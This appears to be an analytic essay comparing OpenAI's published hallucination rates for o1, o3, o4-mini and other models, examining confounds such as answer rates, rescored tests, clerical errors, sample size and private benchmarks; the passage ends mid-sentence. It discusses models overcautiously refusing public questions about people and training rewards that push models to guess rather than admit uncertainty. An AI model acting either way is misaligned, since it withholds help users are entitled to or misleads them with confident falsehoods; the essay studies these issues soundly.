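# Confounds in comparing hallucination rates across OpenAI's reasoning models

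## What OpenAI measured and what could confound it

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. OpenAI checks for this by asking its models factual questions and counting the wrong answers. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety and evaluation reports that accompany its models. Since September 2024, OpenAI has released reasoning models, the o-series, which write out a long series of intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. OpenAI (2024) reported in its December system card for o1 that o1-preview and o1 hallucinated less often than GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time.

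The trend then reversed with two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, whose system card OpenAI (2025) published on April 16, 2025. On PersonQA, an in-house test of facts about people, o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for o1.

In its one-paragraph explanation, OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini to do worse than the larger models, since small models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It described the gap between o1 and o3 more than it explained it, saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The accuracy scores fit this, as o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and o1 answered 47%. OpenAI said only that more research was needed into the cause. The blogger Willison (2025) copied the passage five days after the release, and his copy has only PersonQA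 scores, so OpenAI must have added the results of a second test, SimpleQA, later. The gap in hallucination rates is smaller on SimpleQA, with o3 at 51% and o1 at 44%, while o4-mini is at 79%.

Willison doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the dozens of headlines it got. Some of that coverage also suggested a cause. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, which draws on a New York Times report, presents reasoning models as a class as the most likely cause. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because o1 is also a reasoning model and had the lowest rate of the three. If training is to blame, the cause must be something that changed in training between o1 and its successors.

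### How a reasoning model is made

OpenAI builds a reasoning model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. For gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models with downloadable weights, this meant trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model acquires most of its knowledge of the world during pretraining, along with a tendency to make things up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, while a pet's birthday doesn't. A model that never learned the birthday can still produce a plausible date.

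Post-training is all training after pretraining, and its central part for the o-series is reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem and gives an answer, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reinforcement learning recipe is the choice of problems, rewards, penalties and compute.

The argument against the training recipe is that its reward can favor guessing. If the grader gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a guess has an expected score equal to its chance of being right, while "I don't know" scores 0. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, which is still better than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post,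 argues that training and evaluation reward guessing in this way. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1+k). With k = 9, that threshold is 90%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) discusses this setting as a way of scoring tests.

A second ingredient that could matter is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Developers who use one keep a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning, and train the model to maximize

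reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference)

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference, averaged over the trained model's own outputs. An output that is now four times as likely contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference.

In a toy example, a guess would be right one time in five, and the reference model guesses half the time and declines half the time. With the 1-or-0 reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of guessing by e^(0.2/β). The trained model then guesses 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and always with no penalty. So a developer who weakened or dropped the penalty between two models could get a model that guesses more often without changing the reward.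 But if the reference model already guesses too often, the penalty helps preserve that habit.

It is unclear how much of this applies to o3, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the model. In the training sections of the o1 and o3 system cards, OpenAI does not describe a reward scheme, list the tasks, or mention a KL penalty. The closest description is in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web-research tool built on an early version of o3. OpenAI trained that tool on tasks with known answers and on open-ended tasks with scoring rubrics, using another model as the grader. OpenAI adds that post-training "may also reward factuality", which would reduce the incentive to guess if it happened.

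Some evidence does not fit easily with the simple explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) noted that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, and suggested that reasoning might help a model notice what it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning did not, then, turn the first reasoning models into compulsive guessers. Researchers have tried to settle the question by experimenting on other models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (May 2025) finds higher hallucination rates after training on long chains of thought and proposes answer-only rewards as a possible cause. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of a complete post-training pipeline as still in dispute.

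### The two tests

SimpleQA is public and well documented. It has 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote the questions, and a second trainer answered each one independently. OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of those are still flawed. A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged.

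SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. The 51% hallucination rate for o3 therefore doesn't measure how often it errs in ordinary use. The test is large enough that sampling error for a score near 50% is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the 7-point gap between o1 and o3 is not due to chance in which questions OpenAI included.

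The same calculation isn't possible for PersonQA, because OpenAI hasn't released the questions and its cards don't give their number. OpenAI describes the test as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and the deep research card adds that the facts fall into 18 categories. According to that card, some reference answers were out of date, so the research tool could correctly name all of a well-known person's children and be marked wrong because the answer key listed fewer.

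### What the percentages are percentages of

OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate for each test. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and most of the cards describe the hallucination rate as "how often the model hallucinated". Only the gpt-oss card specifies that this means answering the question incorrectly. The cards also say that both tests measure accuracy on "attempted answers", which suggests that OpenAI excluded questions a model declined to answer.

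OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, not the share of those it attempts. Wei and colleagues report that o1-mini answered 8.1% of all questions correctly and 63.4% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 28.5%. Its error rate among attempted questions was therefore about 89%. OpenAI's December card gives the same model an accuracy of 0.07 and a hallucination rate of 0.60, close to Wei and colleagues' shares of all questions. The o4-mini scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's post on hallucination lists 24% of all questions as right, 75% as wrong and 1% as abstentions, and the gpt-oss card gives an accuracy of 0.234 and a hallucination rate of 0.750.

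PersonQA has no such breakdown, and the choice of reading could change which model comes out ahead. If 47% were o1's accuracy on attempted answers, o1 would have got 53% of its attempts wrong, against 41% for o3, the newer model. But OpenAI uses the same phrase for SimpleQA, where the figures are clearly shares of all questions, so the PersonQA scores very probably are too.

On that reading, two more measures follow from the published pair:

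- The non-answer share is 1 minus accuracy minus hallucination rate.
- Error among answers is the hallucination rate divided by the sum of accuracy and hallucination rate.

On PersonQA, o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and 33% incorrectly, and left the other 8% unanswered. Of the answers it gave, 36% (0.33 / 0.92) were wrong.

Treating the remainder as questions the model declined is an inference. SimpleQA has a grade for declined questions, but on PersonQA the remainder might include partial answers, replies the grader could not classify, or refusals unrelated to uncertainty. OpenAI has long trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that training could make them wrongly refuse PersonQA's questions about people. GPT-4o left about 20% of PersonQA unanswered but only 1% of SimpleQA, which is consistent with this explanation.

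Other testers calculate "hallucination rate" differently. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* explains that the rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. By that formula, o3's 33% on PersonQA would become 80%.

### The scores

The table lists the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models and of three chat models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the much larger GPT-4.5). The system cards for o3-mini (OpenAI, January 31, 2025) and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 27, 2025) report PersonQA scores but not SimpleQA scores. The SimpleQA scores for those two models come from the GPT-4.5 launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, February 27, 2025).

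| Model | Date of card | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | PersonQA non-answer share | PersonQA error among answers | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA non-answer share | SimpleQA error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dec 5, 2024 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Dec 5, 2024 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 65% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 91% |
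| o1-preview | Dec 5, 2024 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 29% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 51% |
| o1 | Dec 5, 2024 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 27% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 48% |
| o1-mini | Dec 5, 2024 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 57% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 90% |
| o3-mini | Jan 31, 2025 | 0.217 | 0.148 | 0.635 | 41% | 0.15 | 0.803 | 0.047 | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 20% | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.004 | 37% |
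| o1 | Apr 16, 2025 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 25% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 48% |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 51% |
| o4-mini | Apr 16, 2025 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 5, 2025 | 0.298 | 0.491 | 0.211 | 62% | 0.168 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 5, 2025 | 0.155 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 77% | 0.067 | 0.914 | 0.019 | 93% |

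Rounding in the cards can shift the calculated columns by about a point. o1 has two rows because its PersonQA scores changed between December and April. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI lists GPT-4o's PersonQA scores as 0.28 and 0.52, which are GPT-4o-mini's scores in the December card. This looks like a labeling mistake, because OpenAI had still listed 0.50 and 0.30 for GPT-4o in the deep research card two days earlier.

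In the table, o3-mini has the lowest PersonQA hallucination rate, at 15%. But it answered only 22% of the questions correctly, and 41% of the answers it gave were wrong. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would put it ahead of GPT-4.5, which answered far more questions correctly and was wrong in only 20% of its answers.

### Confounds and mediators

Suppose a woman buys a new bicycle and her commute gets ten minutes shorter. If she also moved closer to her office that week, the move is a confound, because it happened at the same time and could have shortened the commute by itself. If she instead rides faster because the new bicycle is lighter, her speed is a mediator, because it is how the bicycle shortened the commute.

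In the April comparison, the cause being studied is o3's reinforcement learning recipe. Ignoring a confound would attribute too much of the gap to the recipe, while adjusting for a mediator would hide an effect the recipe really had. Some factors could be either. If o3 declines fewer questions because its rewards favored guessing, its readiness to answer is a mediator. If OpenAI separately relaxed the way its models handle questions about people, the same readiness is a confound, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

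Five factors could account for some or all of the gap:

- How often each model answers. A model that declines less has more chances to be wrong, even if its answers are no less reliable.
- Size and stored knowledge. This is OpenAI's own explanation for o4-mini, and it cannot be carried over to o3 without evidence that o3 knows less than o1.
- The base model. OpenAI does not name the base models under o1 and o3 in their cards, and a different one could bring different knowledge and different habits of guessing.
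- Web search. Both o3 and o4-mini can browse, and looking things up tends to reduce hallucination. OpenAI states that it ran the gpt-oss tests without browsing, but in the April card it does not say either way.
- The test itself. o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 20% in December and 16% in April, so part of the distance between o1 and o3 depends on which card supplies the o1 score.

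## How the same model got different PersonQA scores

OpenAI has published conflicting PersonQA scores for both o1 and o4-mini. In December 2024, it reported that o1 answered 55% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly. In April 2025, it reported 47% and 16% for the same model. The difference affects the comparison with o3, whose hallucination rate of 33% is about twice o1's April rate but only 1.65 times its December rate.

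The change for o4-mini was larger. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss card, the model's hallucination rate fell from 48% in April 2025 to 36% in August 2025, while its accuracy was 36% both times. This 12-point drop is more than two-thirds of the 17-point gap between o1 and o3, and OpenAI did not comment on it when presenting the new score.

Scores on SimpleQA, the public test, have changed too, though mostly by less. The August scores for o3 and GPT-4o in this table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which has no PersonQA scores in its hallucination section.

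| Model | Test | Dates of the two cards | Correct | Incorrect | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | Dec 2024, Apr 2025 | 55% → 47% | 20% → 16% | 25% → 37% |
| o4-mini | PersonQA | Apr 2025, Aug 2025 | 36% → 36% | 48% → 36% | 16% → 28% |
| o1 | SimpleQA | Dec 2024, Apr 2025 | 47% → 47% | 44% → 44% | 9% → 9% |
| o3 | SimpleQA | Apr 2025, Aug 2025 | 49% → 54% | 51% → 46% | 0% → 0% |
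| o4-mini | SimpleQA | Apr 2025, Aug 2025 | 20% → 23% | 79% → 75% | 1% → 2% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | Dec 2024, Aug 2025 | 38% → 44% | 61% → 52% | 1% → 4% |

Both PersonQA hallucination rates fell because each model answered fewer questions, but o1 and o4-mini lost different kinds of answers. The share of questions o1 answered correctly fell by 8 points, and the share it answered wrongly fell by 4. That is close to its original mix of right and wrong answers, so its accuracy on the questions it answered barely rose, from 73% in December to 75% in April. o4-mini lost only wrong answers, which reduced the share of its answers that were wrong from 57% to 50%. These are net changes, and individual questions may have moved in any direction between correct, wrong and unanswered.

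o1's scores would look like this if it had started refusing some questions about people whether or not it knew the answers. o4-mini's would look like this if it had become better at noticing what it didn't know, or if OpenAI's grader had stopped counting vague replies as wrong.

### What may have changed between the cards

OpenAI gives a partial explanation in the April card, noting that comparison values for live models such as o1 come from the latest versions, so they "may vary slightly" from the values at launch. The o3-mini and GPT-5 cards include the same note. A live model is one that customers are using, and OpenAI can update it without changing its name. Between December and January, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's question) over conflicting instructions from the user. Its score on a test of such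 conflicts rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

Updates can also change how often a model hallucinates. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 dated seven weeks apart. The newer one had a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 52%, up from 49%.

Still, an 8-point fall in accuracy is a lot for a value that may vary "slightly", and new training is only one of the possible causes. OpenAI could also have changed:

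- The system prompt. In the December card, OpenAI lists it among the reasons a model's scores may vary. It can matter a good deal, as OpenAI showed in January 2026 when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through a system prompt update.
- Reasoning effort, or how long the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI built three settings into the gpt-oss models. Moving from the lowest to the highest raises the larger model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 85.9% to 90.0%. OpenAI doesn't give the effort setting alongside its PersonQA scores.
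- The grader or its instructions, for instance on whether a hedged or incomplete reply counts as an answer.
- The answer key, since OpenAI knew by February 2025 that some of the reference answers were out of date.
- Web access, which OpenAI ruled out for the August run only.

A corrected answer key alone can't explain either change, because it would turn wrong answers into right ones, or the reverse, but not answers into non-answers. Either the model must have declined more often, or the grader must have classified more replies as non-answers.

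OpenAI's standard test of harmless requests provides some evidence that o1 became more inclined to refuse, but the test itself probably changed. In December, o1 complied with 93% of the requests, compared with 79% in February and 86% in April. GPT-4o also fell, from 91% in December to 71% in February, and a change in the test is a more likely reason for both drops than a change in both models.

OpenAI's January PersonQA scores for o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini match the December ones after rounding. The test may be very stable when nothing else changes, or OpenAI may have copied the old scores into the January card. Either explanation could also apply to o1's SimpleQA scores, which were identical in December, February and April.

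Comparisons within one card are therefore safer than comparisons across cards, because OpenAI probably tested the models on the same questions with the same grader. The headline figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini all come from the April card, so they are safer to compare. Comparing o4-mini with o3-mini, which OpenAI tested in January, means using figures from different cards. The o4-mini rerun suggests that this comparison could be off by 10 points or more.

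### The GPT-4.5 card's scores for GPT-4o

One change in the published scores was probably a clerical mistake. In the first version of the GPT-4.5 card, from February 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the PersonQA scores of GPT-4o-mini (0.28 and 0.52). Both scores are unlikely to have matched by coincidence, even if GPT-4o had become much worse in what OpenAI described as its "most recent public update".

The mistake may have started in the o3-mini card four weeks earlier. OpenAI labeled a column of scores "GPT 4o-mini" in that card's table but called the model GPT-4o in the text. The text also says that o3-mini performs on par with or better than GPT-4o and o1-mini. The GPT-4.5 card repeats this sentence with GPT-4.5 in place of o3-mini, although its table has no column for o1-mini. OpenAI seems to have reused the earlier passage and copied the scores with it.

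OpenAI does not always rerun the comparison models for these cards. Other GPT-4o figures in the February card also appear to be carried over from earlier tests. The model's score for conflicts between system and user instructions is 0.68, the same as in December, even though OpenAI had reported 0.78 for the updated model in January.

*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, then repeated the wrong figures, giving GPT-4o's scores as 28% and 0.52. OpenAI may have corrected the card by April, since Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* cites the card for a GPT-4o hallucination rate of 30%.

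The mistake distorts comparisons between reasoning models and chat models. The 33% hallucination rate for o3 is slightly worse than GPT-4o's correct rate of 30%, but it looks like a large improvement over the incorrect 52%.

### Could chance explain the differences?

OpenAI has not disclosed how many questions PersonQA has, which matters because a short test gives noisy scores. Willison wrote in April 2025 that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. In the same April card, OpenAI does give the size of a virology test (350 questions) and of a test on laboratory protocols (108).

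It is still possible to work out what a small test could explain. Suppose a model gets a share p₁ of n questions wrong, and another model, or a later version of the same one, gets a share p₂ wrong. If the two sets of questions are independent random samples, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between o1 at 16% and o3 at 33% is 6.0 points. The observed gap of 17 points is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 200 tries. The table applies the same formula to other changes and to a test with 500 questions.

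| Difference | Standard errors if n = 100 | Standard errors if n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 in April, hallucination rate (16% and 33%) | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| o4-mini in April and August, hallucination rate (48% and 36%) | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| o1 in December and April, hallucination rate (20% and 16%) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| o1 in December and April, non-answer share (25% and 37%) | 1.9 | 4.1 |

If PersonQA has only 100 questions, the o4-mini change could easily be noise, since chance would produce a change of 1.7 standard errors about once in 12 tries. With 500 questions, chance would produce the o4-mini change only about once in 8,000 tries, so OpenAI must have changed something about the model or the procedure. The doubling from o1 to o3 is unlikely to be luck with either number of questions.

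The independence assumption is a simplification, because OpenAI presumably asked every model the same questions. The correct standard error depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. With 100 questions, the gap between o1 and o3 would be 2.5 standard errors if they never missed the same question and 4.5 if o3 missed every question that o1 missed. Models tend to get the same obscure facts wrong, so the true figure is probably toward the upper end of that range. Repeated questions also make the difference between o4-mini's two scores less likely to be due to chance than the table suggests.

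The decimals in the January card help estimate the test's actual size. OpenAI gives six PersonQA scores to a tenth of a percent: 28.4, 52.4, 19.6, 27.4, 21.7 and 14.8. A test with 100 questions can produce only whole percentages. A test with 500 can produce only even tenths, which rules out 21.7%. The smallest number of questions that can produce all six scores is 521.

That calculation assumes that OpenAI asked each question once and used the same number of questions for all three models. If it averaged several attempts at each question, the set could be smaller. Still, the larger of the two sizes in the table seems closer to the actual size, so the o4-mini change is more likely to be real than due to chance.

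OpenAI could help settle this by publishing a margin of error. It already calculates 95% confidence intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities, but its system cards give none for PersonQA. An interval would cover only random variation, so it would not show whether OpenAI had changed the system prompt or the grader.

Changes in SimpleQA scores are easier to judge because the test has 4,326 questions. Between April and August, o3 improved by 5 points, which is more than four standard errors. Repeated runs also seem to agree closely when done around the same time. In two cards published two days apart in August, OpenAI reports accuracies of 23.4% and 24% for o4-mini, and a hallucination rate of 75% in both. So scores drift on this public test as well as on PersonQA, because OpenAI's models or methods changed between April and August.

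### What OpenAI gains and loses by keeping the test private

Because PersonQA is private, nobody outside OpenAI can see which questions o3 got wrong but o1 didn't. Outsiders also can't correct the answer key, see how the grader treats a partly correct reply, or check whether the questions stayed the same between system cards.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of PersonQA's grader with human reviewers. It did publish one for a different test, which used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. On that test, the automatic grader and the humans agreed on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. PersonQA's questions should be easier to grade than free-form conversation.

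Grading errors could affect o1 and o3 equally and leave the comparison between them undistorted. But they would widen the gap if, for example, o3 wrote longer replies and the grader marked a reply wrong for any false detail. This is worth checking because OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall". If that means more claims per reply as well as more questions answered, some of o3's extra hallucinations might be errors in details that o1 didn't include.

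Keeping a test private does reduce the chance that its questions and answers end up in the training data, where a model could memorize them and score well as a result. OpenAI calls one of its biology tests "uncontaminated" because it created the test in-house with a partner and never published it. It warns that some risk of contamination remains for its version of a published test, since people have discussed the original online. The facts in PersonQA are public, so they do appear in training data, but the exact questions are less likely to appear there alongside OpenAI's reference answers.

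SimpleQA lacks this protection because OpenAI released it in October 2024, six months before o3. Outsiders can't check whether its questions got into o3's training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero points on both naming its main public data sources and disclosing whether any third party has access to the data.

The scores offer little evidence that SimpleQA leaked. A leak would have helped o3 answer more of the test correctly, so the test would understate how much o3 makes up. But in April, o3's accuracy was only 2 points higher than o1's on SimpleQA, compared with 12 points higher on the private test.

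Publishing PersonQA now would solve only part of the problem, because an outside tester would also need the April 2025 versions of o3 and o4-mini. The o4-mini scores suggest that a later version can behave quite differently. In a later note on its April 2025 launch post, OpenAI states that both models are no longer available in ChatGPT and are deprecated in its developer API, which means it plans to withdraw them there too.

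### Why the rise is mostly on PersonQA

The increase in hallucination from one generation of models to the next is much larger on PersonQA than on SimpleQA.

| Comparison | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 16% → 33% (up 17 points) | 44% → 51% (up 7 points) |
| o3-mini to o4-mini | 14.8% → 48% (up 33 points) | 80.3% → 79% (down 1 point) |

The 80.3% for o3-mini comes from a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 launch post, and Futurism's report on that chart also attributes the figure to o3-mini. The PersonQA scores for o3-mini and o4-mini come from different cards, but the 33-point rise between them is too large to attribute to the kind of change seen in o4-mini's rerun. Even with o4-mini's lower August score, the rise is 21 points.

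If the newer training recipe had made models more prone to invent facts of every kind, hallucination rates should have clearly risen on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. The small models' flat SimpleQA result is only limited evidence against that explanation, because o3-mini already answered about 95% of the questions, mostly incorrectly. Its successor could hardly guess more often, so SimpleQA could barely measure an increased tendency to guess. The same limit applies less strictly to o1, which left 9% of the questions unanswered.

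On PersonQA, o3-mini left about 63% of the questions unanswered, compared with about 5% on SimpleQA. If it declined to answer whenever it was unsure, it should have declined often on SimpleQA too, where it got only 15% of the questions right. Something specific to PersonQA must have kept its hallucination rate low there. It could be the subject of the questions, the instructions that came with them, or the way OpenAI graded the replies. Whatever it was had much less effect on o4-mini three months later.

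Results on FActScore, a public test, give some reason to think that o3 and o4-mini are weak on questions about people in general, not only on PersonQA. FActScore asks models to write biographies of notable people, and OpenAI measures the share of false claims. In OpenAI's chart of results without web access, the rates appear to be 24.2% for o3, 37.7% for o4-mini and 5.6% for GPT-4o. These figures are tentative because the match between bars and models is inferred from the order of the chart's legend. The chart also leaves out o1 and o3-mini, so it can't show whether the weakness was new in April 2025.

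### Were the earlier models more cautious about people?

One explanation for the contrast is that o1 and o3-mini applied their privacy training too broadly and declined to name a politician's children or a scientist's birthplace, even though these facts are public. These refusals would lower their hallucination rates on PersonQA but have little effect on their SimpleQA rates. If OpenAI then fixed this in o3 and o4-mini, the newer models would have higher PersonQA hallucination rates even if they were no more likely to guess.

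This account would explain why o3-mini answered nearly all of SimpleQA but little more than a third of PersonQA. It also fits the change in o1 between December and April, when its right and wrong answers fell by roughly the same proportion. If a model declines more questions because it is unsure, it should mainly lose wrong answers.

In OpenAI's refusal tests in the April card, however, o1 was no stricter than its successors about requests for personal data that models should refuse. On highly sensitive data, o1 responded safely 96% of the time, compared with 100% for both o3 and o4-mini. On extremely sensitive data, the scores were 98% for o1, 100% for o3 and 99% for o4-mini. The newer models were also better at refusing to identify people in photos when users tried to trick them into it (95% for o3, 88% for o4-mini and 77% for o1). Nor was o1 unusually prone to refuse harmless requests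 in general, since it complied with 86% of them, compared with 84% for o3 and 81% for o4-mini.

These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out. Most of them measure how well a model refuses requests it should refuse, whereas PersonQA scores would be affected if a model refused questions it should answer. The score for harmless requests is more relevant, but OpenAI doesn't report it separately for questions about people.

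Special caution about personal information is an untested hypothesis. OpenAI could test it by sorting o1's non-answers on PersonQA into those that mention privacy and those that mention a lack of knowledge. Outside researchers who still have access to the older models could instead ask each one for equally obscure facts about people and places, and check whether it declines to answer more often about people.

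## o1 and o3 on the same questions

The April 2025 scores support OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims than o1. On PersonQA, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%, while the share of answers that were wrong rose from 25% to 36%. So o3's answers were less reliable, but their error rate rose much less than the hallucination rate, which doubled.

The two changes multiply. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, write the relationship as

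hallucination rate = share of questions answered × error among answers

o3 answered 1.46 times as many questions as o1, and its error among answers was 1.41 times as high. Multiplying the two gives 2.06, which is the doubling in the headline. By this measure, answering more and erring more contributed about equally.

The 17-percentage-point gap between o1 and o3 can be divided between answering more questions and making more errors per answer, but the division depends on which change is applied first. If o1 had answered 92% of the questions, as o3 did, and kept its own error rate, its hallucination rate would have been 23.4%, so answering more would account for 7 points. If o1 had kept answering 63% but with o3's error rate, its hallucination rate would have been 22.6%, so answering more would account for 10 points.

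Even 10 points could be too low, because the share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on which questions it attempts. A student who stops leaving the hardest exam questions blank will get a larger share of answers wrong without having forgotten anything. The rise from 25% to 36% could likewise come from attempting harder questions.

### Where the extra answers came from

Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more correct and 17 more wrong. These are net changes, so o3 could have kept all of o1's correct answers and added 12, or lost some and added more than 12. The table shows two made-up examples with the same totals.

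| o1's result | Questions per 100 | o3, if it only added answers | o3, if it also changed some of o1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 47 correct | 40 correct, 7 wrong |
| Wrong | 16 | 16 wrong | 3 correct, 13 wrong |
| Not answered | 37 | 12 correct, 17 wrong, 8 not answered | 16 correct, 13 wrong, 8 not answered |
| o3's total | 100 | 59 correct, 33 wrong, 8 not answered | 59 correct, 33 wrong, 8 not answered |

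In the last column, o3 gives wrong answers to 7 questions that o1 got right. That would be a real loss of reliability, but the published scores would not show it. With 47 correct answers from o1 and 59 from o3 on 100 questions, the totals guarantee only that both models got at least 6 of the same questions right. The totals also show that o3 answered at least 29 of the 37 questions that o1 left unanswered, because o3 left only 8 unanswered.

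o1's higher December 2024 scores offer a clue about what o1 knew. In April, 75% of its answers were right. In December it had given 12 more answers per 100 questions, including 8 correct ones, or 67%. Going from there to o3's 92 answers adds 17 more, of which only 4, or 24%, are correct. This is roughly what would happen if all three sets of answers drew on similar knowledge and the more talkative models went further into questions they barely knew.

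The December scores also suggest that o1 had stored some of the facts it declined to give in April. Such facts could account for up to 8 of o3's 12 extra correct answers. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI may have changed the grader or the prompt between the two cards, and because these differences are also net figures.

o3 answered more SimpleQA questions than o1, which had left few unanswered. The net increase in correct answers was about 22% of the net increase in answers, though rounding alone could put the true figure between 11% and 33%.

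### What the extra answers are worth

Whether o3's extra answers are an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model's average score per question is then

accuracy − L × hallucination rate

As before, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The table gives the PersonQA scores in points per 100 questions.

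| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | o1, April 2025 | o1, December 2024 | o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 47 | 55 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39 | 45 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 31 | 35 | 26 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | −5 | −40 |
| 9 | 90% | −97 | −125 | −238 |

With the April scores, o3 scores higher than o1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is small, and lower when it is large. They tie when the penalty on o3's 17 extra wrong answers cancels the gain from its 12 extra correct ones, at L = 12/17, or about 0.71. That penalty corresponds to answering only when at least 41% confident. This threshold equals the share of o3's net extra answers that were correct (12 of 29), because extra answers raise the score only if they are right more often than the threshold. Rounding in the card means the threshold could be anywhere from 38% to 45%.

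o3 compares less favorably with o1's December scores, gaining only 4 correct answers per 100 questions and adding 13 wrong ones. The penalty per wrong answer at which the two models tie falls to L = 0.04 / 0.13, or about 0.31 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 24%. With a half-point penalty, o3 scores higher than o1 did in April but lower than o1 did in December.

There is no agreed penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers. The paper also describes a "net score" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a full point for each error. By that measure, o1 scores higher than o3 with either baseline.

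At a penalty of 3, all three sets of scores are below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. But this is a harsh way to judge o1 and o3, because OpenAI hasn't published the PersonQA prompt and may not have told the models that a wrong answer was worse than no answer.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

The best-known explanation for why training might produce a model that answers too readily comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang. They begin with pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so one can use it to classify statements as valid or invalid by setting a cutoff. The authors prove that a well-calibrated base model produces errors at roughly twice the rate at which this classifier makes mistakes, or more. (Calibrated means, loosely, that its probabilities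 match how often things occur in its training text.)

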